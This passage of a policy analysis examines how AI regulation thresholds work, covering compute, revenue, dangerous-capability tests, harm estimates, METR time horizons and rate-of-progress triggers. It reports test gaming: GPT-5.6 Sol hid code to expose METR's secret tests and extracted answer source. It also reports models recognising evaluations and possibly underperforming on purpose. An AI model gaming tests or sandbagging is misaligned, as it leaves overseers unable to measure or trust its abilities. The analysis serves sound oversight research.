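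More importantly, a more efficient method can put a powerful model below a compute threshold, but a law that starts at $1 billion in annual spending would still cover a company that spends $3 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. It almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a law aimed at models above that figure would have missed it, while one aimed at OpenAI as a company would have included it automatically.

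California gets only part of this benefit, because its law places no duties on a company, even one with high revenue, if all the company's models stay below 10^26 operations. The revenue test makes the compute threshold less burdensome for small firms but doesn't stop it from missing efficient models.

California's threshold also creates a delay because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a "large frontier developer" until January 2028. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon of its best model could grow almost sevenfold in a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reference to planned spending avoids most of this delay if companies report their plans honestly.

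Money can be as hard to count as operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could avoid oversight if the rules counted only the final training run and left out repeated work and abandoned versions. The proposal's total for research and development would cover more of these costs than a figure for one model. But a large technology company would still have to separate its general-purpose AI research from its other research, and it would have a reason to undercount the former.

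### Small companies and cheap copies

Company-based triggers are weakest against small firms with capable models. In June 2025, MiniMax, a Shanghai company previously known for AI-generated video games, had a model, M1, that was competitive with leading systems by the company's own data (Fortune, 2025). Fortune put M1's training cost at about 1/200 of GPT-4's. The true cost may be higher, since a company may publish the cost of only one phase of training. But even if it was ten times the published figure, a spending threshold high enough to spare most start-ups could easily have missed MiniMax.

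Matching an earlier frontier model becomes cheap over time, even for a company of ordinary efficiency. A training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million in 2024. If methods improve threefold a year and chips continue to get cheaper at the recent rate, a developer could train an equally capable model for about $1 million in 2027. A revenue or spending threshold low enough to catch that developer would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

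New York's 2025 bill treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A start-up could therefore distil another company's model for $10 million and have no duties under the bill.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal focuses on the new and poorly understood risks that appear first at the largest developers. It can give the public some warning, though perhaps not much, before smaller firms acquire the same abilities. At the rates above, an ability that requires a $1 billion training run today would require a $100 million run about 19 months later.

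## Thresholds on the results of dangerous-capability tests

A threshold on test results can catch a small firm that trains a dangerous model cheaply, which compute and revenue thresholds will miss, but only if somebody tests the model. Several steps also separate a test score from the harm a regulator wants to prevent, and fast growth can make any of them fail.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

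Suppose a company fears that criminals will use its model to break into thousands of business networks. It first has to identify which ability would let them do this, such as carrying out a whole intrusion without an expert's help. Then it needs a test that indicates whether the model has that ability. AISI, for example, has run models on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The company might set its alert threshold at half the steps, and its experts would examine the model more closely once it reached that point. If they judge that the model has the ability described in the company's policy, the company has to put safeguards in place.

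OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards for the company's "High" level in cybersecurity. They include training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated classifiers that look for suspicious activity and send risky requests to a less capable model.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies describe the abilities that trigger safeguards. The table paraphrases the versions the paper used, which date from April 2025 to April 2026.

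| Company | Hacking | Biological weapons, lower level | Biological weapons, upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Significant help for expert teams towards damage far beyond past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add harm on that scale | None |
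| OpenAI | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats | Critical: help for experts with new threats, or doing the whole job without human help |

Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on how much extra harm a model would cause, whereas OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level for hacking without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy described a worrying hacking ability but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

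Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and published the results. Mythos Preview did better on this test but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy.

A company can restrict a model without a formal threshold. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocks high-risk hacking tasks, and organisations must apply for access to a less restricted version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether such restrictions came at the right time.

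### Tests that become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which experts translated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, into probabilities for a model of real-world risk. The paper proposed using the results to assess future models. Sixteen months later, the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench because it was saturated.

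A score cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) can. If the odds double at regular intervals, the number of doublings between an alert score a and a threshold score b is:

log2[(b/(1 − b)) / (a/(1 − a))]

If the alert is set at a score of 20% and the threshold at 80%, the odds of success have to rise from 1/4 to 4, which takes four doublings. That gives the regulator 16 months of notice if the odds double every four months, and eight if they double every two. Above 80%, each doubling adds less to the score, and the next three take it to 89%, 94% and 97%.

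Scores on Anthropic's own test of finding known software flaws have entered this range. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose by about a tenth, but the odds of finding a flaw almost doubled, from 4.3 to 8.6.

Tests with many steps have a different weakness, because models can go from never finishing to finishing regularly in a short time. If a model had a 90% chance of success at each of 32 steps, it would complete the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would complete it 52% of the time. The results that Anterola and colleagues collected for the simulated network show a similar change:

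| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 of 32 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 6 of 10 |

On 5 February, Opus 4.6 would have triggered an alert threshold set at half the steps, 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 would have triggered an alert set at a third of the steps the previous November, giving the company more than four months' warning.

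Running only a few attempts also makes the result uncertain. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The models in the table had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, although their results were still improving with larger budgets.

Whether a test counts as saturated can depend on who runs it. CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. The best published success rate on the full set was about 20%, but OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own software. A law that refers to "a score of 50% on CyberGym" would therefore need to specify the tasks and the set-up.

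Companies can replace a test that is no longer informative, but they can't compare the new results directly with the old ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company suspected contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also ran an older model on it for comparison.

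Saturation is most damaging to tests that can only rule an ability out. A model that fails an exercise easier than a real attack probably cannot carry out the attack, but the company learns very little if the model passes. As models improve, they pass more of these easier tests, and unless harder ones are ready, the experts can no longer rule the ability out.

### Wording that nobody can apply

In biology, the wording of companies' thresholds has caused as much trouble as their tests. Anthropic has a lower threshold, CB-1, and an upper one, CB-2. In an April 2026 document about Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" CB-1. CB-2 was even less useful if read literally, because Anthropic thought that many existing models already gave experts "significant help". It thought this literal reading did not reflect the danger it had in mind,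 and judged that Opus 4.7 did not pass CB-2.

The phrase "significant help" can become easier to satisfy even if the wording stays the same. Early models were weak in biology and could give hardly any significant help, but once models can save a specialist days of reading, almost any AI research assistant qualifies, even though it may not bring anyone closer to building a weapon. Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes.

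Anthropic runs trials that measure *uplift*, the improvement in people's work when a model helps them. It decided in advance that an uplift ratio of 2 would be a warning signal. Anterola and colleagues report a ratio of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 that November. At that pace, the ratio would have reached 2 within about six weeks. But Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

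The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A company that followed the ratio strictly would have treated 1.97 as safe and 2.01 as dangerous, a difference too small for its trials to measure.

Other biology tests measure something easier. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge in virology, human experts score about 22%, while GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024 and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026. If a company had set its threshold at expert level, models would have passed it years before anyone could show that they help a novice succeed in a laboratory.

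The newest results have the same problem. In Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered that classification.

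### Safeguards before proof

*Precautionary activation* means treating a model as if it has a dangerous ability when the company can neither prove nor rule out that it does. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Irregular, an outside tester, found in its *Model Evaluation* that the model was strong at individual tasks but completed none of the full attack scenarios. Irregular described High as a cautious approach to release and said that "canary thresholds", which are similar to alert thresholds, may trigger it.

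Before this decision, OpenAI had predicted in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, which covers an earlier model, that its models would cross the High threshold "in the near future".

The next level followed within seven months. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused some of its work with the model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Further tests confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

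Precautionary activation provides a safety margin of no preset size. The margin is the time between when the safeguards take effect and when a model actually crosses the threshold. If GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that was truly High, the February decision provided a margin of about 11 weeks, and the real interval between High and Critical was little more than four months.

In biology, nobody can calculate the safety margin even in hindsight. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past the CB-1 threshold in May 2025, and in April 2026 it still could not tell whether Opus 4.7 was past it. The safeguards arrived at least 11 months early if Opus 4.7 was still below the threshold, but only just in time if Opus 4 had already passed it.

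A more precise test reduces the safety margin unless the company also keeps a buffer, because it lets the company wait longer before starting safeguards. With a crude test, the company loses the ability to rule out danger sooner, so the safeguards start sooner. The company also decides when its own doubt is serious enough to require them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated models as past their lower biology thresholds, while Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its equivalent. The models may have differed, but the thresholds are worded too loosely for outsiders to tell.

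Early safeguards also block legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many were harmless (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says its protections are as strong as before. If that is right, most of the blocks it removed were not protecting anyone. But as with compute thresholds, complaints mostly create pressure to loosen the safeguards.

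A safeguard can also be officially in place but missing in practice. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biology filters did not cover these chats for 11 months. Anthropic had activated its safeguards, but the threshold alone gave no way to detect the gap.

OpenAI has now reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its framework, so a later model could be several times as capable as Astra without crossing another threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite the framework in August and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

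### Models that recognise a test

All of these judgments are harder if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security.

This mainly affects low scores, which might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. A high score still proves the ability, because a model cannot fake completing a 32-step attack.

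Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Models without the ability score low on the company's test 95% of the time, and models with it score low 10% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 10%. But if models with the ability sometimes hold back and score low 40% of the time, the same low score reduces the chance only to about 30%.

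Anterola and colleagues suggest that deliberate underperformance by the model may explain the dip in Anthropic's biology trials, though noise could explain it just as well. Either way, a threshold that releases a company from its duties when a model scores low will become less safe as models get better at recognizing tests. Setting an alert threshold at a lower score can allow for this, but causes more false alarms.

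### Thresholds based on expected harm

A regulator could start with the amount of harm that society will accept instead of with a test. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

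Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that AI companies define such limits and use them to help set capability thresholds. They point out that companies have mainly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster, and have paid less attention to how likely that is. A limit on harm would also let a company compare different dangers on one scale, so that it avoids spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. Setting the limit before seeing the results also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

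The basic calculation is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For example, if there are 10,000 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $100,000 of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million. A regulator would compare the $25 million increase with the limit.

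*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides this into six steps. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each one into measurable parts and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how much each score would change the parts, and combine the answers. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to produce a distribution of harm, which might show, for example, a 90% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

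For an attack with several stages, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the necessary knowledge and, with that knowledge, a 2% chance of completing the practical work, the attack has a 1% chance of success. Perfect knowledge would only double that chance, while raising the practical stage to 20% would multiply it by ten. A model can therefore reach the top score on a test of knowledge while the real danger hardly increases.

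Anterola and colleagues applied the method to hacking. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. Their reference point was $1 billion, the property damage at which California's law treats an incident as catastrophic. To keep the added cost below that, safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of what public access allows. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests. That leaves 8.5%, so refusals alone would probably not be enough.

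Most of these numbers are rough. The $500 billion could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion. If harm grew in step with an ability that doubles every four months, that tenfold range would equal 13 months of progress. About 73% of the central estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, where better defences could cancel much of the effect, and the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the estimate is the total for a year of mostly small ones.

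The conclusion about public access still holds despite these doubts, because even the lowest figure is far above $1 billion. Whether restricted access is safe enough depends on assumptions that nobody has tested.

### A floor for hacking but none for biology

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for hacking that is simpler than the calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes the full 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a token limit and a number of attempts fixed in advance. They chose zero because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because people would dispute any other figure.

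The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering it. But with the type of interval chosen, a single success puts the lower end above zero. Whether a model triggers the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

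They also acknowledge that the trigger does not depend on the harm estimate, which in fact implies an earlier trigger. If a model like Mythos Preview adds 68 times the acceptable harm, mostly through simple crimes, then weaker models that never completed the attack may already have exceeded the limit. The floor is also provisional because two models had passed it before Anterola and colleagues published it on 20 July 2026. They therefore suggest higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-protected systems. Six weeks later, the capabilities OpenAI described for Astra came close to the highest of these levels.

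They could not set even a provisional floor for biology. Hacking leaves records of attempts, successful break-ins and losses, so analysts can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three numbers in the formula are guesses. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This is rare evidence that attempts may occur, but it doesn't show how many there are or how often they would succeed.

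No biology test provides a floor as the simulated network does for hacking. The knowledge tests are saturated or measure only part of the process, and other companies cannot repeat Anthropic's trials. Anterola and colleagues say a floor would need expert estimates showing, with high confidence, a large gain in the practical stages where attackers now fail. Those estimates do not exist yet. Meanwhile, automated laboratories may make the practical stages easier, so the lack of a floor does not mean there is plenty of time.

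### Whether a limit on harm lasts longer

A harm limit of $1 billion a year does not go out of date when models get better at tests. When a test saturates, analysts can replace it and estimate which score on the new test corresponds to the same harm, whereas a law that names a score would need an amendment. Koessler and colleagues also expect harm limits to leave companies free to invent cheaper and better safeguards.

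But a company still needs a test to know whether it has reached the limit, and experts have to redo the translation for every new test. The Cybench translation was useful for 16 months at most. If choosing a test, gathering experts and agreeing on their estimates takes a year, the regulator will have a working trigger for only a few months at a time.

A harm limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy to do. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different experts estimate different parts of the chain, so that nobody can steer the total, or having the regulator check the estimates. Agreeing on the limit may be just as hard. Existing rules differ by a factor of 100,000 in the yearly probability they accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

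For these reasons, they want decisions to rest mainly on capability thresholds, with harm limits as a further input. This is sensible for hacking, where a harm estimate can show that a threshold score is far too lax even if it can't determine the right score. In biology, harm estimates add little for now, and precautionary activation remains the only safety margin available.

How long a harm limit lasts also depends on what the harm is compared with. If a company counts only the harm its model adds to what rival models already make possible, the added harm shrinks as everyone's models improve. Each release could stay under the limit while the total possible harm keeps growing. OpenAI's lower biology threshold avoids this by comparing the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021.

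## Thresholds on autonomy and on the speed of AI progress

Autonomy adds to many kinds of danger, whereas tests of hacking and biology each cover only one. A model that can finish long pieces of work alone is more useful to a criminal and can do more damage if it pursues aims its developer never intended. A threshold on autonomy is usually a time horizon. Companies also worry that autonomous models will speed up AI research itself, so they have written *rate thresholds*, which depend on how fast capabilities grow rather than the level they have reached.

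### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It compares a model's success rate with the time that skilled professionals need for the same tasks. When several professionals complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. The professionals have about five years of experience on average but are new to the task, so a two-hour task would take a freelancer two hours and someone who already knows the project probably less.

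The model then makes six attempts at each task, up to a limit on time and tokens. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has a simple form in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h/t)^b

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a 50% success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

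The two figures can differ widely. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours at 50% but only 70 minutes at 80%, which implies that b is about 0.6. GPT-5.2, released eight weeks earlier, had 5.9 hours and 66 minutes. In those eight weeks, the frontier roughly doubled by the 50% figure but barely moved by the 80% figure, so a legislature's choice between them would have greatly affected how much progress it measured.

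Over longer periods, METR finds similar trends at both success rates. But both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. A law can't use a much higher success rate, because METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, and its whole collection contains 228.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

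### What a law would have to specify

The success rate is the easiest choice to write down, but the set of tasks matters at least as much. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer visually, by clicking through windows as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Time horizons on real work can differ too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. That puts their 50% time horizon at around three hours or less, although METR had measured 12 hours for a competitor's model released eight months earlier.

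Success rates at OpenAI also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A law could hardly use such a figure directly, because staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose differently as the agents improve.

The law would also need rules for timing the people who attempt the tasks. METR counts only successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, since a failure after five hours suggests that the task takes longer than that.

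The testing software can also affect a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, it gave five models the same tasks in the old and new versions. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in the old version and 78 in the new one, so it would have exceeded a 90-minute threshold only with the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, though that difference may be due to chance.

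A limit on how much a test can spend is hard to keep current. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, with the heaviest users at about ten times that. Even if a test's budget looked generous when lawmakers set it, the test could soon understate what people get out of the same model. A limit set in tokens goes out of date as models become able to use more of them, and one set in dollars does as prices fall.

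### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

The law must also specify what happens when a model cheats on a test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

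| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11.3 hours, 12 minutes below the 11.5-hour threshold that a legislature might have set in February 2025. If METR leaves out the cheating attempts, the model is at six times the threshold. If METR counts them as successes, the model scores 270 hours, more than 23 times the threshold. Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring rule can change the result by as much as about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

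METR normally records a failure when a model steals the answer, because the model has not done the task. But the same model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no loophole, so recording a failure could understate its ability. Leaving these attempts out avoids wrongly counting them as successes or failures, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

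Under the standard rule, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a law that used this rule would set lighter duties for a less trustworthy model. A regulator could avoid this by treating a high rate of cheating as reason enough to examine the model more closely. If the three methods put a model on different sides of the threshold, the regulator could treat it as above the threshold until someone has closed the loopholes and repeated the test. However, METR believes that the rate of cheating depends partly on the wording of the instructions.

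### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR published its enlarged collection of tasks on 29 January 2026. On 8 May, 99 days later, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 tasks in the collection take people eight hours or more, which is too few to measure the limit of such a model's ability.

This limits the margin that a law can have, because a longer margin puts the threshold further beyond what testers can measure when lawmakers choose it. If a legislature had wanted two years of warning in February 2026, when the best time horizon was about 12 hours, the threshold would have been 138 hours, or more than three working weeks, even at the old pace of 207 days per doubling. No test tasks were that long, and to make one, METR would have had to pay several professionals for three weeks each.

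Most human projects that last months also involve other people, while METR's tasks are for one worker alone. METR gives the example of a model with a three-year time horizon, which might mean that it can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or without any. No task in the collection involves such feedback, so the meaning of a three-year horizon is not yet clear.

On 20 November, more than six months after the warning, Kinniment and colleagues published results from the newer collection, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one task, which involved scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks can measure more capable models, but a law that named the January collection would now need an amendment to use them. Lawmakers could avoid this by telling the regulator to use the best available collection,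 though the regulator would still have to work out which new value corresponds to the old threshold.

Other measures of time horizons have also hit ceilings. A small team measures models' time horizons when they don't write out their reasoning, a condition under which progress had been slow. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that these time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team estimates that OpenAI's September model is probably at 15 to 40 minutes, but says it is hard to be confident because Astra can do nearly all the tasks. A threshold set at the 7 minutes forecast for 2028 would have lasted about five months.

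### Company thresholds on the speed of progress

A rate threshold needs only scores that are comparable from one model to the next, not a test that covers the whole range of ability. All three leading companies have a threshold of this kind for automated AI research. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 wording, as Cotra quotes it, and the versions of the other two companies' thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026.

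| Company | Speed-up | Compared with | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice as fast | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research | Not fixed, since the company may "observe or expect" it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

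To meet OpenAI's threshold, a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, would have to take four weeks. Anthropic explained in its April 2026 policy that double speed means making two years' progress at the old rate in one year.

If AI progress meets Anthropic's condition, a two-year safety margin therefore runs out in one year. At OpenAI's fivefold rate, it lasts less than five months. So a rate threshold can serve as a check on all the others, because once progress crosses it, the regulator knows that its other margins are too short.

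Doubling the overall speed of progress takes far more than doubling the output of researchers. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of efficiency gains in one year.

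Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that new methods come from both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, researchers have to work about nine times as fast to find improvements three times as fast, because 9 is the square of 3. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because, she argues, faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

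Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model sped up their work about 12 times, according to The Indian Express. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

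In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks the company already has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the data fit either view.

The baseline adds to the doubt. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy refers to the time before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping in 2025, the rate before it contributed much may have been lower than METR's baseline, and the true ratio higher.

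Outside reviewers have repeatedly been less sure than Anthropic that it was below the threshold. In May, METR found that a report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

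A company may have crossed a threshold in July and still had not declared it crossed in early November, by which time several months of lead time were already gone.

### The fivefold test

Anterola and colleagues proposed a version in July 2026 that outsiders can calculate. A company crosses their threshold when its models improve at least five times as fast as a fixed baseline over at least three months. They measure progress with the ECI. If a company's best model scores C1 on its release date t1, and an earlier leading model of the same company scored C0 on date t0, the rate of improvement is:

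rate = (C1 − C0) / (t1 − t0)

The regulator divides this by the baseline rate. If the previous model came out less than three months earlier, the regulator uses the one before it, so that a company cannot escape the test by releasing models frequently.

The worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index on 7 April 2026. It is compared with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 on 24 November 2025, because Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days before Mythos Preview. The gain is 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of 175.

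Anterola and colleagues read these scores off a chart. If each of the four is wrong by one point in the least favourable direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, a wide range but still well below 5.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a later case. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's models rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, though this calculation is rougher and covers a longer period. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

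| Case | Recent rate, points a year | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.5 | 43.6 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 (period too short) | 53.9 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| Fable 5 against Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 13 | 1.7 |
| All Anthropic models to October 2026, including unreleased ones | Not given | Not given | 1.9 |
| OpenAI since August 2025 | 16.4 | 14 | 1.2 |

A single jump has more effect on the ratio when the period is shorter. Companies can also lower their ratio by delaying an announcement. If Anthropic had waited another 60 days before announcing Mythos Preview, the comparison would have been with Opus 4.6, and the same score would have produced a ratio of 1.7. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but only an auditor with access could confirm it.

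They chose a factor of five because they see it as a minimum that all three companies have already accepted. Moving at twice the baseline for a year produces one extra year of progress. So does moving at five times the baseline for three months, which produces 15 months of progress in three. But a company moving at twice the baseline will never cross a fivefold threshold, and a company moving at four times the baseline would use up a two-year margin in six months without crossing it.

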